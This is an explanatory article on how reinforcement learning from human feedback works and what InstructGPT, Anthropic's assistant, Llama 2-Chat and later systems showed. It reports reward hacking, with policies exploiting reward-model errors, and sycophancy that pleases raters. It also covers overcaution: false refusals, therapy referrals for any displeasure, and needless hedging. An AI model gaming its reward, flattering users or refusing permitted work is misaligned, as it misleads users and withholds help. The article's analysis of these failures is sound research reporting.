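# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in practice: reported results and difficulties in deployed systems

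## How preference training works and what counts as working

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF is one form of preference-based fine-tuning, which trains models on judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers apply these methods after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems based on RLHF.

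A model trained only to predict text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training, answers George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, whose further training included preference training, names Bush, dates his two terms and stops. Lambert credits RLHF mainly with changes in style (tone, format and warmth) and with a smaller gain in capability. Style has no correct answer to check against, which is much of the reason people disagree about whether the training has worked.

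The method was first used on tasks that did not involve language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. The agents had no access to the true score, people judged less than 1 per cent of their behaviour, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times the size trained only on examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with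 human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions with OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose answers the company's contractors preferred to those of the far larger GPT-3. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same method, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through a screening test, and the demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues point out a weakness of imitation, which is that the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an unimportant choice between synonyms. Imitation is also expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their statistical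 survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to write an ideal one.

In the next step, the fine-tuned model generates several answers to a prompt, and annotators, people paid to judge or write responses, rank them. InstructGPT's comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. A comparison records which answer the annotator preferred but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions, may not show how strong that preference was.

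The developer then trains a reward model on these choices. This is usually a language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, replaced by a layer that outputs a single number. To connect numbers with choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Christiano and colleagues liken to the Elo ratings of chess players. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r,

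P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers to the same prompt score 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that annotators will pick the first answer 73 times in 100. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first answer and 1.31 if not. Training on thousands of comparisons reduces these penalties by adjusting the scores to fit the choices. Scores of 102 and 101 would yield the same 73 per cent, so a reward score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

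The formula assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. If half of them prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, the best-fitting scores rate the two kinds equally, even though no annotator does. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, but this doesn't account for real differences in taste.

Last comes optimisation. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is now a policy, a rule for choosing responses. It answers fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

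E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved between the two, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer the charge is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If training has made an answer twenty times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.3 off that answer's reward.

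Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason matters more for deployed systems. A reward model is a measurable proxy for what is actually wanted, and its scores for unfamiliar text are extrapolations. If a policy is optimised hard enough against the reward model, its score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

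These steps can be repeated. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeatedly collect comparisons on the newest policy and retrain. In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the data, reward models, safety policies and test prompts all change repeatedly. The later stages of training also include methods other than RLHF, such as reinforcement learning on tasks like mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Attributing a product's improvement to RLHF after a round of updates therefore requires a comparison in which everything else stayed fixed, and such comparisons are rarer than announcements of improvements.

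### PPO, GRPO, DPO and rejection sampling

OpenAI used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm to train InstructGPT. PPO scores each generated answer and compares the score with a forecast from a separate value model. It makes answers that score above the forecast more likely and those that score below it less likely, while a clipping rule limits the size of each update. PPO requires a lot of memory and computation because the developer has to run the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model together.

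*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. The policy produces several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely. Removing the value model saves a lot of memory and computation because it is typically as big as the policy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek used GRPO, with a KL penalty, on a released general model.

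Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, whose best solution has an exact form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale. Read backwards, that equation expresses the reward as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two answers to one prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a penalty on the policy alone:

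−log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Training becomes an ordinary classification problem on a stored set of pairs. The policy generates nothing while it trains, so in this basic form annotators never get to judge the new kinds of answer it has begun to give. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO-based training there.

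Rejection sampling is the simplest of these methods. The model generates several answers, the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and the model trains on it as though a person had written it. Best-of-N selects an answer the same way but gives it to the user instead of training the model on it. Both methods depend heavily on the reward model. Liu and colleagues warn that generating more candidates in best-of-N can make it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's errors.

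The choice among these methods affects cost and stability a good deal. It does not change the question that the annotators answered.

### Four meanings of "it works"

A developer who says that preference training worked may mean only that the reward score went up. Since the algorithm maximises that score, a rise shows little more than that the optimiser works. It is also not enough for the reward model to predict unseen comparisons well. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation favours the answers with the highest predicted reward, and among many candidates those tend to be the ones whose scores are too high. They mention repetitive and overly verbose answers that score well but that people judge poor. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without delivering what the reward was meant to measure.

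A better claim is that annotators prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, because it rests on people reading the actual outputs. The result still depends heavily on how they judge them. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and found that labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. An earlier summarisation project had produced summaries that labellers rated highly but its researchers considered fairly poor. Length can also skew the comparison. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, the preference for their models over the posters' summaries fell by about 5 points, but their largest model was still preferred around 65 per cent of the time.

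Companies also judge models by live metrics. In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to different models and compares clicks, ratings, return visits or revenue. The test measures real users pursuing their own purposes, and random assignment allows differences between the groups to be attributed to the model. The metric is still a proxy, however, and two metrics can give conflicting results, in which case whether the model succeeded depends on what the company wanted. Rawat describes a YouTube test of a recommendation algorithm, not a language model, in which watch time rose by 0.85 per cent but the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 per cent.

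Most people would take "it works" to mean that users end up better off: the code still runs next month, the medical question got a correct answer, the student can now do the problem alone. Measuring this requires follow-up and an agreed definition of benefit, and companies seldom report it. Benefit to users can also diverge from every other measure. For example, sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interest, may please annotators and raise ratings while leaving users worse informed.

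### Three substitutions

Evidence for one of these claims is often used to support another by substituting one measure or group for another. The most familiar substitution treats annotators' judgments as if they were users' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. They found that contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which rules out dependence on particular individuals. But a contractor judging a stranger's request still does not need the answer and may be unable to check it.

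Offline evaluation tests a model on fixed prompts before users see it, using those prompts to stand in for live traffic. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from the Playground, a web page where customers tried models out, and OpenAI excluded data from customers who used its API in production. Chat made up 8.4 per cent of the prompts in the comparison data and open-ended text generation 45.6 per cent, which is not the mix one would expect in a chat product. The researchers kept test customers separate from training customers, which guards against memorisation but doesn't help if people start asking for different things.

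A new policy can change the situations it has to handle, because users respond to its answers. Rawat simulated this problem in a shop that sets discounts, and tried to rank six pricing policies from stored records alone, using an estimator of each policy's long-run value. With records from a single randomised policy, the estimated ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true one, so it was useless. The best policy spent three-quarters of its time in market conditions that those records barely covered. With records from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. The numbers will not transfer to conversations, but the reason for the failure applies to any system that changes its users' behaviour.

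The training set-up often causes the remaining substitution, of short-term reactions for lasting value. Rawat describes InstructGPT's set-up as a single step: the policy gives one response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The reward therefore doesn't reflect what the user does later in the conversation or the following week. Live tests cover a longer period, but usually only until the experiment ends. Users give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the harm from a confident wrong answer may never appear in the company's logs.

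### What the evidence can establish

Developers' technical reports are the best source on how training proceeded, and they can show gains on benchmarks and in annotators' judgements, but they usually contain little about what happened to users. Randomised live tests can establish a causal effect on the chosen metric for the people and weeks in the test. Researchers can attribute that effect to preference training only if the two models differ in nothing else. A documented failure in a large product proves that a problem can get past a company's checks, though one case can't show how often this happens. Studies of annotators reveal whose judgements enter the reward and how consistent those judgements are. Leaderboards compare many models but cannot separate the effect of one training method from everything else that differs between them. In the laboratory, researchers can fix the true reward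 in advance and observe the learned reward diverge from it, but the preferences are artificial and the models are often small.

Most field results come from the companies that sell the product. Rawat finds that almost every confirmed deployment of reinforcement learning, in any domain, comes from a handful of large platforms and AI laboratories, including Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, because they have the traffic, records and engineers. These companies also choose which experiments and metrics to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. A company has little reason to publish an update that did nothing, so published gains are probably larger than typical ones.

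## What developers report about training general assistants

The fullest early accounts of training an assistant on human preferences come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Ouyang and colleagues described OpenAI's InstructGPT in March 2022. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a 52-billion-parameter assistant built at Anthropic. Meta published *Llama 2* (2023) alongside the models themselves, including chat versions, called Llama 2-Chat, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the researchers wrote openly about failures and costs as well as results.

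| | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2-Chat (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | about 40 contractors | crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | annotators hired through vendors |
| Authors of the requests | mostly OpenAI's customers | the judges themselves | the judges themselves |
| Judgements | rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of 33,000 prompts | about 162,000 comparisons | about 1.42 million comparisons |
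| Rounds | mostly one, with some data from later models | three stages, the last with roughly weekly updates for five weeks | 14 weekly batches and five successive RLHF versions |

A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. OpenAI's 33,000 rankings therefore yielded at least about 200,000 pairs, more than Anthropic collected. Meta collected several times as many as either, and its weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last.

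### The size of the gains

OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without the extra training, 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's share fell to 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prefix designed to put it into an instruction-following mode. The first figure therefore overstates what the training added, because GPT-3 could already produce some of the preferred behaviour with a better prompt. InstructGPT won 73 per cent of comparisons with a model of the same size that had learned only from demonstrations, which is a closer test of preference training.

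Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks written as instructions. The FLAN version won only 30 per cent of comparisons with the demonstration-trained model, and the T0 version 27 per cent. The researchers attributed this partly to the mix of tasks. The public collections consist largely of classification and question answering because these are easy to score automatically, but such tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

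InstructGPT's results on narrower measures were mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer when the prompt didn't ask, and far more when the prompt asked for toxicity. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Most of these results are consistent with a model that had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

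Anthropic hired professional writers to compose the assistant's side of a set of conversations, and annotators preferred the trained model's responses to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading this as a measure of performance on real tasks. Their warning was justified because they told annotators to reward honesty but did not expect much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Someone who has no need to click on a link may prefer a response with a dead one to a careful human answer.

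Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, with three annotators judging each pair of answers. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36 per cent of the comparisons, tied 31.5 per cent and lost 32.5 per cent. Excluding ties, it won about 53 per cent, and Meta described the two models as on a par. Automatic scores suggested a much larger gap. With GPT-4 as the judge, on a different and smaller set of prompts, Meta's latest model won more than 60 per cent of the time. Meta's own reward models showed an even wider margin, which is unsurprising since the company had trained the policy to score well on them.

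Meta listed gaps in its human evaluation. The prompts included no coding or reasoning problems, and in longer conversations annotators rated only the final answer. Meta's researchers thought it would be more informative to have people complete a task and rate the whole experience.

### How far InstructGPT's judges were from its users

The feedback used to train InstructGPT came from contractors, not from the customers who submitted prompts through OpenAI's live API, although the model is sometimes described as trained on user feedback. Contractors had to infer what a customer wanted from the text of the request. OpenAI told them to skip requests that were too unclear, but they still marked the intention as unclear in 7.9 per cent of the test prompts.

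Many of OpenAI's customers were developers building products for other people, so the contractors rating answers often could not tell who would read them. Early in the project, the researchers asked contractors to mark potentially harmful answers, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Ouyang and colleagues note that a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

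For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which skewed the user base towards their networks. People seldom gave the original GPT-3 instructions because it did not follow them well, so contractors wrote 89 per cent of the prompts in the demonstration set, which was used in the first stage of training. Customers wrote 80 per cent of the prompts in the comparison set and all of those used in reinforcement learning.

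OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If anything, this change should have counted against InstructGPT, which makes the measured gain a little more credible. The researchers also worried that prompts written for early versions of InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly.

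At Anthropic and Meta, annotators wrote the requests and then judged the answers, so they did not have to guess what the requester meant. This setup differs from real use in another way, because people paid to invent requests do not have to rely on the answers. Meta used no data from its own users at any stage of training.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI observed one when they trained GPT-3 with PPO. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. This concerned them because developers have an incentive to skip training a model to behave well if that training makes it worse at useful tasks.

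Their remedy was to keep some of the original training going. Pretraining adjusts a model so that it gives higher probability to real text, and each adjustment follows a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights improves the objective fastest. OpenAI mixed pretraining gradients into the PPO updates, so that the policy maximised

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + γ · E[log π(x)],

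where the second expectation runs over passages from the pretraining data and γ sets how much they count. With γ at zero this is ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. With the mixture, losses shrank on all the benchmarks, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It remained behind on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

The researchers also tried the simpler approach of raising β to hold the policy closer to its starting point, but the reward dropped substantially and performance on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This is probably because the KL penalty is calculated on the policy's answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely require, whereas pretraining text exercises many skills directly.

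Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to train models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The smaller models became much worse on a wide range of benchmarks. The two largest improved when tested without worked examples and held steady when tested with them, with a trivia test as the main exception. Anthropic got these results without mixing in pretraining data. It also applied RLHF on ordinary conversation to models that had already specialised in code, and their programming scores rose. The researchers concluded that studies limited to small models could give the wrong impression of how much RLHF harms performance.

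Model size cannot fully explain why the two companies' results disagree, because the GPT-3 model that lost benchmark performance had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest. The choice of benchmark cannot fully explain it either, since HellaSwag scores rose at Anthropic but fell at OpenAI before OpenAI applied its remedy. The companies used different data, starting models and settings, and neither varied these one at a time. Lower scores may also partly reflect a change of style. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of text a model is likely to produce, and Bai and colleagues point out that a rigidly formatted benchmark may then require answers in a form the model now rarely produces.

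### Helpfulness, harmlessness and needless refusals

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions even when they could lead to harm, and so largely avoided having to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic tried to train for both and found that they conflict. A reward model trained only on comparisons about helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and one trained only on comparisons about harmlessness was similarly poor at picking the more helpful one.

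The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness showed in the policies. Many of Anthropic's early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can score very well on harmlessness by recognising and declining risky requests, but it needs knowledge to be helpful. The harmlessness score therefore neared its maximum while the helpfulness score still had much room to improve.

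Anthropic's data collection method made the problem worse. To explore how badly the models could behave, it asked annotators to provoke harmful responses and pick the *more* harmful of two at every turn, and the conversation continued from that response. The resulting comparisons provided plenty of information about what to avoid, but after the first turn they had no examples of a very good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explained the danger and tried to dissuade the person. Anthropic partly fixed the imbalance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and its researchers advised others to have annotators choose the best response instead.

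Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. On Meta's test data, 89 per cent of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses scored that low.

To see how safety training affected helpfulness, Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data increased, safety scores improved a great deal and the average helpfulness score stayed level. But when the researchers talked to the models, they noticed that those with more safety training answered some questions more conservatively, so they trained a classifier to count false refusals,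 meaning refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns.

Meta's model wrongly refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary helpfulness prompts, or one in 2,000, even when trained with all the safety data. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. On both sets the rate rose as Meta added safety data. People whose innocent requests often contain alarming words, such as nurses or crime novelists, would presumably be refused far more often than the 0.05 per cent figure suggests. Meta acknowledged that its safety tuning sometimes went too far and that users might find the model overly cautious.

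InstructGPT had a milder version of the same problem. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed several factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. On this account, contractors favoured answers that hedged, the reward model learned that preference, and the policy learned to hedge even on simple questions.

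### Why each new model needs new comparisons

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the answers it was trained on. Meta's researchers therefore thought it important to collect comparisons on the latest version of the policy before each new round of tuning, so they gathered them weekly, in 14 batches.

Bai and colleagues measured the decline by dividing their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second only to check its progress. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, which suggests that the policy was learning to exploit that model's particular errors. The check can miss errors that both reward models share. Direct tests with annotators gave a similar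 result. The policies improved during training, but the improvement did not match what the reward model's scores predicted.

Part of the reason is how far a policy has to move to earn a higher score. The researchers found that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. They suggest this happens because, for small changes to a policy, the expected reward grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square.

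Anthropic trained the best policy it could, had annotators compare its responses, added those comparisons to the pool, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. It repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. It also tested whether fresh data mattered by training one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses, and another using the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and recent models. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. This is among the strongest results in any of the three reports, because only the source of the comparisons differed.

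New comparisons also become less informative as the model improves. Anthropic's final reward model picked the annotators' choice 74 per cent of the time on data from the original model and 67 per cent of the time on data from the newest ones. At Meta, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice about 81 per cent of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, and about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Meta bought more comparisons each week, but the share of these near-ties rose sharply from batch to batch because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good answers.

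Repeated rounds can also undo earlier progress. Meta trained its third RLHF version only on answers sampled from the second, and the new model was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. The average reward had kept rising, so the researchers noticed the regression only by reading the poems. Meta then began including the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this solved the problem, although it gives no figures.

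Llama 2-Chat also stopped following instructions that should hold for a whole conversation, such as a request to act as a particular public figure. It followed them in every test at the second turn, in 10 per cent of tests at the fourth and in none at the sixth. Meta then generated training conversations with the instruction attached to each of the user's messages, deleted it from all but the first message, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The fine-tuned model followed the instruction through all 20 turns that Meta tested, but the tests covered only hobbies and public figures. People who judge one answer at a time will not necessarily reward consistency across a conversation.

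### Why the training is hard to run

Preference training takes little computing compared with building the original model. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning run took 60, or less than 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. Much of the difficulty is in getting such a run to work at all.

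Memory is one constraint, because PPO runs four models together. OpenAI used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters to train its 175-billion-parameter policy. This saved a lot of computation. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could also be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model.

Small implementation details can decide whether training succeeds. OpenAI first shuffled all its pairs of answers into one large set, as is usual with most training data, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. This happened because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model effectively saw it eight times. The researchers then grouped all the pairs from one prompt into a single training example. This stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on unseen comparisons. It also reduced computation, since the model had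 to process nine answers instead of 36 pairs.

Meta had to rescale its reward scores to a standard range before using them in PPO, to keep training stable and the scores in proportion to the KL penalty. It set β, the weight on that penalty, half as high for its two larger models as for its two smaller ones. The best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the model's answers are, changed with every round of RLHF, so Meta had to retune it each time. Anthropic stopped some runs early because they became unstable. Training was most difficult with small policies, probably because nearly all the comparisons were of text written by a 52-billion-parameter model, and the small models wrote quite differently.

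Generation is inherently slow because a policy must write its answers one token at a time, with a full pass through the network for each token, whereas a model learning from existing text can process a whole passage at once. Meta had divided its model's weights across many processors to train with large batches. This worked well for ordinary training steps but made generation about 20 times slower. The engineers reduced the slowdown by assembling the full weights on each machine before generation and releasing the memory afterwards. An iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model with a batch of 512 took about 330 seconds on average, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations lasted between 18 and 37 hours.

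These difficulties help explain why Meta relied on simpler methods. It trained the first four RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat with rejection sampling alone and added PPO only for the last. It ran rejection sampling only on the largest model and trained the smaller ones on the answers selected from it. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, Meta explored PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO because it needed less computation for large models and performed better.

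The Llama 3 result is good evidence of what suited Meta, but weaker evidence of which algorithm is better. PPO has many more settings than DPO, so a comparison of the two also depends on how well the team tuned each one. This may hardly matter to a company with a product to ship, because a method that works reliably is more useful to it than one that would work better under ideal conditions.

### What human preferences are used for now

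Developers have since relied less on people's direct comparisons in training. In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used feedback from an AI model for harmlessness. Annotators therefore no longer had to compare harmful responses, a task that had been poorly designed in the earlier project.

Automatic checks have taken over another part of the annotators' work, since reinforcement learning on mathematics or testable code doesn't need human judgments. No program can verify the quality of a comforting message to a friend who has lost a job, or of a role-played character. For these tasks, developers increasingly use generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before picking one, instead of only producing a score.

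Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers, picks the better one, and earns a reward if its pick matches the one people chose. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in this method. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can often reach the right one for bad reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It chose the better one, but declared both factually correct and praised the structure of its choice, whereas the human critic had objected to historical errors in the other answer.

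The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, estimate that even leading models give flawed critiques for 20 to 30 per cent of their correct verdicts. They put the figure at 26 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44 per cent for a small model built specifically for the task. The mismatch hardly ever occurred in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right answer.

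Their solution is to collect written critiques from people as well as choices. They gave a reward model extra credit when the main points of its critique matched those of a human critique, and this improved its accuracy on unseen comparisons. Human critiques also improved automated checking. When OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged directly whether a critique was sound, it agreed with the researchers' labels 49 per cent of the time. When it instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 86 per cent. The test had only 49 examples, so both figures are imprecise, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

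Written critiques are expensive, and most existing datasets record only which answer won. Wang and colleagues therefore used a limited set of human critiques to train another model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, then applied it to comparisons that had no human critiques. They had to keep retraining that model as the reward model's critiques changed, for the same reason that Anthropic and Meta had to keep collecting comparisons. With this retraining, the method did about as well as one that used human critiques throughout.

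This research used benchmarks to test ways of building reward models, and it does not establish that any company's assistant became better for its users. It does suggest that annotators, who once made many quick choices, may now give fewer judgements but explain their reasons. An AI system then extends those judgements to everything else, so an error in one of them spreads further.

### What a smaller team would have to take on

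These accounts give some idea of the barriers to training models on preferences outside the large laboratories, but not of how many organisations do it. Data may not be the biggest barrier. Around 20 prolific crowdworkers had produced about 80 per cent of Anthropic's data when it chose whom to keep working with, and a small company could afford a workforce of that size. Anthropic has published its helpfulness comparisons, and Meta started training its own reward models on about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets.

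Public data is of limited use, though, because it records what people thought of other models' answers, and Meta stresses that a reward model has to judge the answers of the particular policy in training. A team that wants to repeat the training cycle has to keep paying annotators and monitor their work closely, since Meta found that demonstrations from different vendors led to markedly different results. It also needs engineers who can tell whether a run failed because of bad tuning or a bad idea. DPO and rejection sampling reduce the need for this engineering skill much more than the need for annotation.

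Small teams tend to work with small models, which lost the most ability from RLHF in Anthropic's 2022 experiments. Small models have improved greatly since then, so the loss may now be smaller. A team can also avoid most of the work of RLHF by starting from a model that a large company has already trained on preferences. Meta released Llama 2-Chat for commercial as well as research use, and a business that adapts such a model to its own documents benefits from preference training without collecting comparisons itself.

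### The missing control group

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had validated their technique in systems that customers were using in production. Customers were using the models, but the experiment measured which answers contractors preferred on requests from outside production. The comparison was fair within those limits, because both models started from GPT-3 and the test requests came from customers who had contributed no training data. The experiment could not show whether customers got more done or would have noticed the difference.

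Meta's comparison with ChatGPT cannot isolate the effect of preference training, even when human annotators are the judges, because the two products also differed in their original training data, their fine-tuning and probably much else. Comparing Meta's successive versions is more promising, but each version used more preference comparisons and a newer reward model than the one before, and the last also used a new algorithm. Reward models and GPT-4 judged most of those steps. *Llama 2* also reports that Meta's researchers used reward scores to choose among candidate models in each round and brought in human evaluators only for major versions. The results omit the discarded candidates, including any that people would have preferred.

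Outsiders can run some comparisons because Meta released the pretrained model as well as the chat model. At 70 billion parameters, the pretrained model scored 50 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the chat model scored 64 per cent. On a test of toxic language, the rate fell from about 25 per cent to almost zero. These differences reflect the combined effects of supervised fine-tuning, safety training and RLHF, and neither test involves people using the model for their own purposes. To find out what preference training did for users, a company would have to fine-tune one model on demonstrations, train a copy further on preferences, and randomly assign users to the two versions over the same period. None of the three companies reported doing this.

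## Live tests in advertising, coding and recommendation

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test in one of Meta's advertising tools. Meta took a model that had learned from example ads, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and randomly assigned advertisers to the version with or without the extra training. The reward was based on whether Facebook users had clicked on ads they saw. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, have also trained models on their users' behaviour. GitHub has published live results for coding models that it trained on other rewards.

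Behavioural rewards remove one weakness of the projects described so far, because they come from the people using the product and no annotator has to guess what a stranger would want. But clicks and keystrokes are still proxies for what users want, and a company has to decide which ones to reward.

### Turning clicks into preferences

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. An advertiser can run up to five versions of an ad, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat fine-tuned to imitate rewrites by the 70-billion-parameter version. Meta trained a second model to imitate contractors' rewrites as well. Jiang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to this second model and called the result AdLlama.

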